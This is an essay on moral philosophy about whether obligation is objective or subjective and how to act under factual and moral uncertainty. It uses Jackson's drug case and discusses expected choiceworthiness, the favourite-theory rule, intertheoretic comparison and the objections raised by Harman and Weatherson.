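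This gives objectivists an answer to Jackson's complaint that their theory cannot guide Jill. Graham compares Jill with a selfish person who accepts hedonism, the view that how well off someone is depends on their pleasures and pains. Hedonism does not refer to this person's beliefs or evidence, but she can still use it under uncertainty by combining its evaluations of possible outcomes with a decision theory. A conscientious person can do the same with an objective moral theory. Applying a subjective theory also requires something besides the theory, namely logic, so it would be odd to object to her use of decision theory on that ground.

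The drawback of objectivism is that it implies a conscientious Jill knowingly does wrong. Zimmerman takes this to refute objectivism, because he thinks a conscientious person would not knowingly do what is wrong overall. Mason (2013) argues more mildly, in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*, that if objectivists tell us to do the "wrong" act whenever it has the best prospects, their view is just prospectivism with awkward terminology. That is fair about Jill's choice, but the views still disagree about Chen, who has done something wrong according to Graham but not according to a prospectivist.

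In a blog post, *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell questions the motive that Graham gives to the conscientious person. Morality cannot require what we cannot do, so one way to avoid wrongdoing is to lose the ability to do good. Suppose that the pharmacy burns down and Jill has nothing to prescribe. She then avoids the certain but minor wrong of prescribing a drug that is less than the best. A good doctor would not be pleased, because she cares about John's health and avoiding wrongdoing is no substitute for it. Chappell concludes that a conscientious person ultimately cares how good her options objectively are, and decides what to do by asking which has the best prospects. He doubts that either side of the debate would deny this.

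Other philosophers keep actual value and add a second requirement. Persson's *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do and ought to try* (2008) proposes that we ought to *do* what maximises actual value but ought to *try* to do what maximises expected value. This needs only one sense of "ought", applied to both doing and trying. Oddly, though, it implies that Jill ought to try to prescribe A, and that if she succeeds, she will have done something she knew she ought not to do.

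Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, in a 1992 article in *Ethics*, likewise hold that the agent should aim at objective value, using expected value as a guide under uncertainty. Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, lists them among philosophers who distinguish objective from subjective reasons, whereas Mason (2017) cites them alongside defenders of prospectivism. The difference matters little in practice, because Jill should prescribe A either way.

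### From the facts to the evidence

Zimmerman wants a single account of obligation on which a conscientious person need not knowingly do wrong. He develops it in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007) with an example from W. D. Ross. Suppose I have promised to return your book by Friday. Ross first thought that I do my duty if and only if the book reaches you. On this view, I do my duty even if I pack the book carelessly, provided it arrives, and I fail if the post loses it, however carefully I packed it. Nine years later, H. A. Prichard had persuaded Ross that my duty is only to aim at your receiving the book.

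Zimmerman rejects both answers. He holds that I ought to do whatever gives me the best prospect of keeping the promise. I fulfill this obligation if I pack the book well and send it by a reliable service, even if the van catches fire. Wrapping it in tissue paper despite clear evidence that the paper will tear does not fulfill it, however sincerely I believe that the book will survive. All that matters here is whether the book arrives, so the best prospect is the highest probability of arrival. In Jill's case, where the possible results differ greatly in value, A offers the best prospect.

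This explains why gambling with John's life is wrong even if the gamble succeeds. As Mason puts it, "risk has found its way into rightness". Her own version requires doing what would make sense given reasonable beliefs, probability estimates and understanding of value. She calls consequentialists who insist on the best option regardless of what they might lose "bestness fetishists".

To separate prospectivism from subjectivism, suppose B is the cure and Jill has read several large trials that clearly show this. She dismisses them because a friend once recovered after taking C, and becomes certain that C is the cure. Prospectivism implies that she ought to prescribe B. Subjectivism implies that she ought to prescribe C, which will kill John, and that she would act wrongly by giving him the drug her evidence supports. Jackson's own theory also implies that she ought to prescribe C, as it did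 for the overconfident Jill. Most people will find prospectivism much more plausible here.

### From the evidence to beliefs

Spelman nevertheless argues that anyone who gives up objectivism because of Jill should adopt subjectivism rather than prospectivism. In a case he adapts from Holly Smith, another doctor, Harry, has read the literature and believes that giving his patient nothing is a much better bet than either of two drugs. A senior colleague tells him that he has misjudged his evidence, which in fact makes one of the drugs a slightly better bet than giving nothing and the other a much worse one. She is called to an emergency before she can say which is which. It would be reckless for Harry to pick a drug, but prospectivism seems to require him to prescribe the one that his evidence slightly favours, just as objectivism requires Jill to prescribe the cure.

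Zimmerman replies that obligation depends on the evidence a person actually avails himself of, not on all the evidence available to him. Harry may then be justified in believing that doing nothing is his best bet. Spelman changes the case so that the colleague tells Harry that his belief is unjustified even on the evidence he has used. Picking a drug still seems reckless, so Spelman concludes that Harry should act on a belief he knows to be unjustified. Zimmerman's reply also makes it harder to criticise the Jill who ignored the trials. If reading and dismissing them does not count as availing herself of them, prospectivism no longer implies that she ought to prescribe B.

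Even so, prospectivists have a good response to Harry's case. Once Harry has heard the colleague's warning, his evidence includes the fact that he cannot tell the slightly better drug from the much worse one, and this may make doing nothing his best bet after all. A similar argument also causes trouble for subjectivism. Zimmerman objects that if our obligations depended on our beliefs, anyone who knew this and knew her own mind could never be mistaken about her duty. Spelman answers that we do not always know what we believe. But then a colleague could tell Harry that he has misread his own beliefs about the drugs and leave before explaining how. If it would be reckless for Harry to guess which option he really thinks best, the argument that led Spelman from an evidence-based view to a belief-based one counts against the belief-based view too. Smith herself took her case to show that either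 prospectivism is false or arguments of this kind are flawed, and the second looks more likely.

Subjectivism also has problems, since it implies that if Hitler sincerely believed that ordering mass murder was best, the order was not wrong. Spelman tries to make this easier to accept by comparing Hitler with a man who sincerely but mistakenly believes that vaccines are dangerous. Given that belief, he says, it would be immoral for the man *not* to warn other parents, and if he has done anything wrong, it was in forming the belief. Hitler may similarly have done wrong by forming his beliefs carelessly or by failing to allow for the possibility that he was terribly mistaken. But under subjectivism, carelessness is wrong only for people who believe they ought to be careful. A fanatic who thinks doubt is treason, and never questions his cause, would do nothing wrong at any stage. Spelman accepts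 that a fanatic did nothing wrong if he was as careful as he thought appropriate and saw no need to hedge.

Jackson's theory is less exposed to this objection. Graham classes it as a mixed view, because it uses the agent's probabilities but not the agent's values. On Jackson's theory, a fanatic who knows exactly what his orders will do acts wrongly even if he thinks the result wonderful. But he may not be acting wrongly if he falsely believes that his victims are about to destroy the world.

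### Advice and new information

Suppose Jill consults Jack, a colleague who knows that B is the cure, before she writes the prescription. He should tell her to prescribe B, and once he has, she should prescribe it. All three views can agree on this, because his advice changes her beliefs and her evidence. They disagree about whether "you ought to prescribe B" was already true when he said it.

Graham has argued that such advice is true and that only objectivism can explain why. In his example, you have promised to turn on a light at six o'clock, but all your evidence indicates that it is earlier. A friend who knows the time tells you that you are morally obliged to turn on the light. The friend seems to be right, and you seem to have had this obligation before anyone spoke.

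Spelman describes several replies. Zimmerman thinks the adviser says something false but may be morally obligated to say it. Mason treats the advice as shorthand for a claim about what the evidence supports from the adviser's point of view. Spelman says Jack is right about what Jill *ought* to do, but that this "ought" does not express a moral obligation. If Jill had prescribed A without consulting Jack and later asked him whether she had violated an obligation, he would say no.

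Zimmerman's reply is the hardest to accept, because it makes much sincere and well-informed advice false. But objectivism has a similar problem, as Chappell notes, because advisers are often only partly informed. Suppose that Jack has seen better trials than Jill and is 95% sure that B is the cure. On the earlier values, prescribing B now has an expected value of 90 and prescribing A has 75, so he should tell her that she ought to prescribe B. If C turns out to be the cure, objectivism implies that his advice was false, though it was just as appropriate as the fully informed advice. People seem to give advice on the best information they have, even if it is incomplete, and Mason's reply fits this practice better than objectivism does.

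Objectivists also appeal to what we say after learning new facts. Ross observed, before he changed his mind, that if he learned all the facts and saw that a different act had been his duty, he would say that it had been the right act all along. Jill's "I should have prescribed B" fits this pattern. Spelman, following Mason, replies that we do not always talk this way. Suppose Luke is about to inject his patient from a syringe labelled as the cure when someone tells him that the labels have been switched. He may well think that his obligation has just changed, and that until then he was obligated to use the syringe labelled as the cure. Since people talk in both ways, neither is strong evidence about obligation.

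### Whether the dispute is about words

On each of these views, it can be true that Jill should choose A, so it is reasonable to ask what their defenders disagree about. Sepielli calls philosophers such as Graham, Mason and Zimmerman "Debaters", because they ask whether obligation is really objective or subjective. "Dividers", such as Dorsey and Parfit, accept both kinds of "ought" and ask how they are related.

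Sepielli's own view is that the subjective "ought" picks out an agent's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. Prescribing A is Jill's best try at serving John's health, even though she knows that A is not the best drug, because objective reasons can be stronger or weaker. Sepielli compares her choice to dividing goods among several people. A just division may be nobody's favourite, but once we have decided that it is just, we do not need to decide again whether to prefer it to the division that suits one person best. Similarly, A is not the best drug in either of the situations Jill might be in, but it is the best choice when she takes both into account. Once she has worked this out, she has no reason to wonder whether to follow the objective "ought" instead.

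If that is right, the Debaters' question makes no difference to Jill's decision, though it could still matter afterwards or to other people. Someone who thinks that she acted wrongly may apologise or offer compensation, and we may be readier to use force against a person who is about to do wrong. Sepielli notes that a Divider can answer by asking directly about apology, compensation and force. Chen's case supports the Divider. A bystander who knows about the bomb may grab Chen's arm, and we can be sure of this without first deciding whether flipping the switch would be wrong as well as disastrous. Similarly, I might owe you compensation for a torn jacket even if I took it by innocent mistake.

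Risberg thinks that when Zimmerman's Jill asks which "ought" really counts, she is asking what to do, which is a different question from what anyone ought to do. She wants some basis for choosing between the objective and the subjective "ought". A plain fact, such as which "ought" people usually follow, would be beside the point. Another normative notion, such as relevance or importance, would also divide into objective and subjective versions, and each "ought" would be the important one in its own sense. On this view, Jill's question has no true answer, and Jill settles it by forming an intention.

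He supports this with a case in which someone can prevent great suffering by lying. Suppose that, contrary to what most of us think, lying is always wrong, and that all things considered she ought to tell the truth. She could know this and still wonder whether to do it. The example is persuasive because she cares about the suffering as well as about doing what she ought. Jill's objective and subjective "oughts", by contrast, both concern John's health, and she prescribes A for his sake, so it is harder to see what she would still have to decide.

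## The case applied to uncertainty about morality itself

Jill knows that what matters is John's health, and lacks only a fact about two drugs. Someone facing moral uncertainty could have all the relevant facts and still not know what to do, because she is unsure which moral claims or theories are true. If Jill should play safe when she cannot tell which drug kills, perhaps a person who cannot tell which moral theory is true should sometimes play safe too, and choose an option that every theory she takes seriously ranks second.

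*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) describes such a choice. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her disabled, with 50 units of welfare, or cure Charlotte completely, giving her 100. If Susan divides it, both survive with 49 units each. She is certain that she should add up welfare, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. Her options, labelled with Jackson's letters, are as follows.

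| | If only human welfare counts | If both count equally | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: divide the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| B: give it all to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C: give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Susan knows that dividing the drug is slightly wrong whichever theory is true. But each of the other options may be gravely wrong, so MacAskill and colleagues think she should divide it. On these figures, dividing the drug has the highest expected value as long as her confidence that chimpanzees count equally is between about 2% and 96%.

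Information about morality can be valuable too. Suppose Susan could buy a letter from her future self for $5, explaining what she concluded about chimpanzees after long reflection. It seems obvious that she should buy it. But on either theory, buying the letter and then treating the right patient is worse than treating that patient and keeping the $5. A view on which only the true moral theory matters cannot explain why she should pay.

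### Field's conditions

In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field sets three conditions for a Jackson case: the agent morally ought to choose an option that is less than the best, she knows it is less than the best, and choosing anything else would be unacceptably reckless.

In one of Field's moral examples, a patient wants his doctor, Tanishka, to remove his healthy left leg because a disorder makes it feel as though it is not his. Patients like him typically feel relief after an amputation, and those who do not get one often attempt it themselves and risk their lives. Tanishka is unsure whether respecting his autonomy or avoiding harm matters more here. She should amputate if autonomy matters more, but refuse and keep him under surveillance if avoiding harm does. Either course would be very good or very bad, depending on which value has priority. Field thinks she should instead refer him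 for psychiatric therapy, which would probably relieve some symptoms without curing him.

Therapy may not be as safe as drug A. It still denies the patient the operation he asked for, which matters if autonomy has priority, and it leaves him free to attempt the operation himself, which matters if avoiding harm does. Field's figures also make caution less compelling than it is for Jill. In her general table, the safe option is worth 0 and each of the others is worth either +100 or −100. At even odds, all three have an expected value of 0, and an agent who was 55% confident in one of the risky options would do better to take it, whereas Jill needed to be more than 87.5% confident. To get her verdict, Field has to add an assumption that Susan's case does not need, either that the safe option does some good, that the bad outcome is worse than the good one is good, or that people should be averse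 to moral risk.

### Averaging over theories

MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons for an option its "choiceworthiness", and each moral theory gives its own account of this. An act's expected choiceworthiness is the average of the values that rival theories give it, weighted by one's confidence, or credence, in each theory. In symbols, if the theories are T₁, T₂ and so on,

EC(*a*) = CW₁(*a*) × Cr(T₁) + CW₂(*a*) × Cr(T₂) + …

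Here CW₁(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of act *a* according to T₁, and Cr(T₁) is the agent's credence in T₁. The last column of Susan's table applies the formula. MacAskill and colleagues hold that an agent should maximise expected choiceworthiness whenever she can compare the theories' values. Non-consequentialists can accept this too, because their theories also treat some wrongs as worse than others.

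A simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, is to do what is permitted by the theory one thinks most likely to be true. Under this rule Susan would never divide the drug, because a theory permits only the options it ranks highest and both of her theories rank dividing it second. She would give the whole vial to Anne if she leaned slightly towards the view that only humans count, and to Charlotte if she leaned the other way. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible fails for the same reason, since Susan is certain that the true theory does not permit dividing the drug.

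The favourite-theory rule also depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people. Her favourite theory is utilitarianism, although she is 98% sure it is false. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule, proposed counting two theories as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. But Tracy's 98 versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they remain separate. Gustafsson has since argued, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that the rule can prescribe a series of choices with less expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence.

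In a 2006 article that helped start the recent debate, Jacob Ross asked which moral theories are worthy of acceptance. In a passage that MacAskill and colleagues quote, he defines accepting a theory as aiming "to choose whatever option this theory would recommend". They object that Susan should accept neither of her theories, since neither recommends dividing the drug. She could accept a third theory that does, but they see no reason for her to accept a theory she knows to be false. This objection is weaker than it looks, because accepting a theory in Ross's sense means aiming to do what it recommends, which Susan can do without believing it.

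In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) extends his account of Jill's choice to moral uncertainty. On this account, dividing the drug can be Susan's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do, even though she knows she has more objective reason to do something else.

### The need for a common scale

Suppose that an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories, which give her options the values from Jill's case.

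| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

A wins easily. But multiplying all of theory 2's values by 8 changes the result, even though it preserves that theory's ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps between its options. A is now worth (75 + 600)/2, or 337.5, and C is worth (−100 + 800)/2, or 350, so C wins. C wins with any multiplier above 7, and B wins with any multiplier below one seventh. Adding a constant to all of theory 2's values would make no difference, because every option would rise equally. We can therefore conclude that A, the compromise, wins only if we can compare the size of differences in value on one theory with the size of differences on the other.

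Jill does not have this problem, because her scale measures how good or bad the results are for John and is the same whichever drug is the cure. Susan's theories also share a scale, because they agree about the value of human welfare and disagree only about whether to include Charlotte's. Other pairs of theories lack this common ground. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who is torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism and could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Utilitarianism requires her to push and Kantianism forbids it. To calculate the expected choiceworthiness of pushing, she has to know whether letting the five die is as bad according to utilitarianism as killing the one is according to Kantianism, and it is hard to see what would settle this.

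MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons often make sense. When the comparisons do not, but each theory still gives meaningful sizes to its own differences in value, they rescale the theories so that the values have the same variance, a measure of spread. In the example above, this cancels any multiplier, so A always wins. When theories provide only rankings, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory, which scores each option by how many others it beats. A beats one option on each theory, while B and C each beat two on one theory and none on the other. With 50% credence in each theory, all three score 1, so the rule gives no reason to prefer A. The case for A, like the case for the safe option in Jill's example, depends on how close it comes to the best option, which a ranking leaves out. Gustafsson argues that his objection to the favourite-theory rule applies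 to both methods, since they avoid direct comparisons between theories.

A related worry is that a theory in which the agent has little credence will determine the choice because it assigns huge stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other has an even chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which assigns −2 to helping the one person and −1 to trying the other room. It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties, which assigns these options −1,000 and −10,000. The expected values are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot helps the one person, as the theory of strict duties recommends.

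Letting a small probability decide is sometimes right. If John's death is worth −10,000, Jill should refuse to gamble even when she is 99% sure which drug is the cure. But she can defend that figure by comparing death with a skin complaint, whereas the robot's figure of −10,000 depends on a comparison between theories that may have no answer. Szabo and colleagues propose, as one alternative, choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median value. This prevents a theory with 1% credence from dominating the choice. But with only two theories, the weighted median follows whichever has more credence, so it has the same trouble with Susan as the favourite-theory rule.

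### Denying the analogy

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think Jill should prescribe the safe drug, but they deny that moral uncertainty calls for similar caution. In Harman's view, what a person ought to do, even in the subjective sense, usually depends on the true moral theory and that person's beliefs about non-moral facts, not on their moral beliefs.

Harman's main argument is about blame. She holds that people are blameworthy for what they do only if they subjectively ought not to have done it. If the subjective "ought" depended on moral beliefs, someone who was certain of a terrible moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman thinks false moral views do not excuse people. One of her examples is Bob, who taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter, Sue. After hearing some conservative speeches, he has 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is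 a grave wrong. If that wrong would be grave enough, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires him to break his promise. Harman says he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. They think Susan is blameless because she has done her best to weigh the moral arguments. Sepielli responds by replacing the agent's actual credences with those her evidence supports. This helps with Bob, whose only evidence for the conservative view is some speeches that do not dispute his belief that women can drive as well as men. It would help less with a father whose whole education had given him good reason to trust the speakers.

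Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, objects to the motives that moral caution requires. He borrows Michael Smith's argument that good people care about things like honesty, justice and their children's welfare, and that caring about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. He draws a parallel with self-interest. Bruce would enjoy playing video games with friends more than visiting an art gallery, but he has a slight suspicion that "higher" pleasures contribute more to welfare. Weatherson thinks Bruce is rational to play the games, because choosing the gallery would require him to care about his welfare as such, instead of the health, happiness and friendship that make it up.

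MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care both about people's welfare and about whether she is acting rightly. They also give a case in which self-interest favours caution. Rebecca is evenly split between thinking that pleasure makes a life good and thinking that self-realisation does. She can devote her life entirely to one of them, or have a life with very nearly as much of each as a life devoted to it would contain. The mixed life is plainly the sensible choice, though each theory ranks it second. Rebecca's case is a better parallel to Susan's than Bruce's evening is, because Bruce is almost certain of his view and has no compromise available.

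Weatherson also argues that a simple principle of moral caution undermines itself. On this principle, it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a definitely permissible option is available. Someone who is sure of the principle, but only almost sure that eating meat is permissible, can infer that it is wrong for her to eat meat, so she cannot coherently remain almost sure that it is permissible. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by distinguishing the "ought" of moral theories from the "ought" that applies to someone who is unsure which theory is true. When Susan concludes that she ought to divide the drug, she has no reason to become less confident in either theory.

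But she may also be unsure about the second "ought". Ted Lockhart recommends the act most likely to be permissible, while Sepielli recommends the one with the highest expected moral value, and someone unsure which to follow seems to need a third rule. Weatherson concludes that every theorist must eventually judge people by a standard they may sincerely reject, so it may as well be a standard about what is really valuable. But the same regress arises for factual uncertainty. Jill might doubt that she should maximise expected value, but that doubt would not make it sensible to ignore the chance of killing John.

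### The steak dinner

Field discusses three contrasts that seem to support Harman and Weatherson. One comes from a pair of cases in Weatherson's paper. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is almost sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic. Using it would be seriously wrong. Martha would rather have steak than tofu for dinner. She has studied the arguments and correctly concluded that eating meat is permissible, though she is not certain. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak, even though ordering the tofu is definitely permissible.

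Field replies that people may also run small factual risks for pleasure. Amber, for example, may drive to an art gallery although she might kill someone on the way. Alternatively, Martha might be acting slightly wrongly, but not enough for us to blame her. Field supports this reply by varying the case. Louise is much less sure than Martha that eating meat is permissible, and suspects herself of wishful thinking. Nora is as confident as Martha, but mainly because the people around her eat meat. Both seem more open to criticism than Martha, although all three do the same permissible thing. This is good evidence that moral confidence and moral evidence affect how we judge people. Weatherson can call people hypocrites if they do what they believe is wrong, but this criticism does not apply to Louise, who is inclined to think that eating meat is permissible.

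The reply works less well for another of Weatherson's cases. Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant, wants an abortion and is almost sure that it is permissible. If she is mistaken, the wrong may be as grave as poisoning someone, so Field cannot say that the stakes are low. Field would have to say either that the burden of continuing the pregnancy justifies the risk or that Agnes should not take it.

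Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference* (2025), agree that the dominant views about such choices demand too much, and object that they also leave no room for acts that go beyond duty. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. On this view, if Martha is permitted to give her own enjoyment some extra weight, she could order the steak, and her moral uncertainty would still count.

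### Huck Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing and therefore wrong. He decides to turn Jim in but cannot bring himself to do it. Most readers think Huck deserves praise. This is puzzling if it is bad to take moral risks, because Huck does something he is convinced is wrong.

Field replies that an act can have both good and bad features. Huck deserves praise for responding to Jim's humanity, and he would deserve more if he had also known that he was doing right. Field invents a cousin, Tuck, who shares Huck's beliefs and helps someone escape from Jim's owner purely to spite the owner. Tuck defies his conscience as much as Huck does but deserves no praise.

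This explains why we praise Huck, but not what he ought to have done. If we calculate expected choiceworthiness from Huck's own credences, he ought to have turned Jim in, which is very hard to believe. Sepielli's version does better, since Huck's days on the raft have given him excellent evidence that Jim is a person whose freedom matters. MacAskill and colleagues do not choose between the agent's actual credences and the credences the agent ought to have, but Huck's case is a strong reason to prefer the credences he ought to have.

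### Moral reformers

The remaining contrast is that always playing safe seems wise with drugs but may seem cowardly in morality. People who challenge their society's moral views face widespread disagreement, which might give them reason to doubt themselves. If they should therefore play safe, Rosa Parks, the American civil rights campaigner, would have been reckless.

Field denies that such disagreement must lower a reformer's confidence. Disagreement matters most when it comes from people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, but defenders of an unjust system may be biased. She contrasts Parks with Martin, who picks up racist views from online forums and shouts abuse at his Turkish neighbours. Both defy majority opinion, but Field assumes that Parks has good evidence for her view and that Martin does not.

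A more direct reply, which does not depend on how confident Parks was, is that conventional behaviour is not always morally safe. Drug A is safe because it is nearly as good as the best drug, whichever drug that is, but going along with segregation would be a grave wrong if the reformers were right. Harman's own example of Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, illustrates this. He believes that he has a minor duty to beat the people he enslaves when they disobey, but he has 10% credence that beating them is deeply wrong. Moral caution would require him to stop. Harman agrees that he should, but she thinks the reason is what he would be doing to them and that his doubts are irrelevant.

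### Where facts end and morals begin

If moral and factual uncertainty affect what someone should do in different ways, it can matter a great deal which kind they have. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat a chicken if chickens are persons, but is unsure whether they are. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. On Harman and Weatherson's view, she might have to find out which it is before she could decide what to eat, even if her credence that chickens are persons would be the same either way.

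Weatherson accepts a similar result. He says that someone who thinks killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and who sees a real chance that cows have souls, acts immorally by eating beef. But someone who sees the same chance that cows have a right to life does nothing wrong by eating it if cows in fact have no such right. He can defend the distinction by saying that the first person risks something she already cares about, whereas the second would have to care about morality as such. That defence is harder to apply to Susan, because she can care about Charlotte's suffering without settling how much it counts, and can divide the drug for the sake of both patients.
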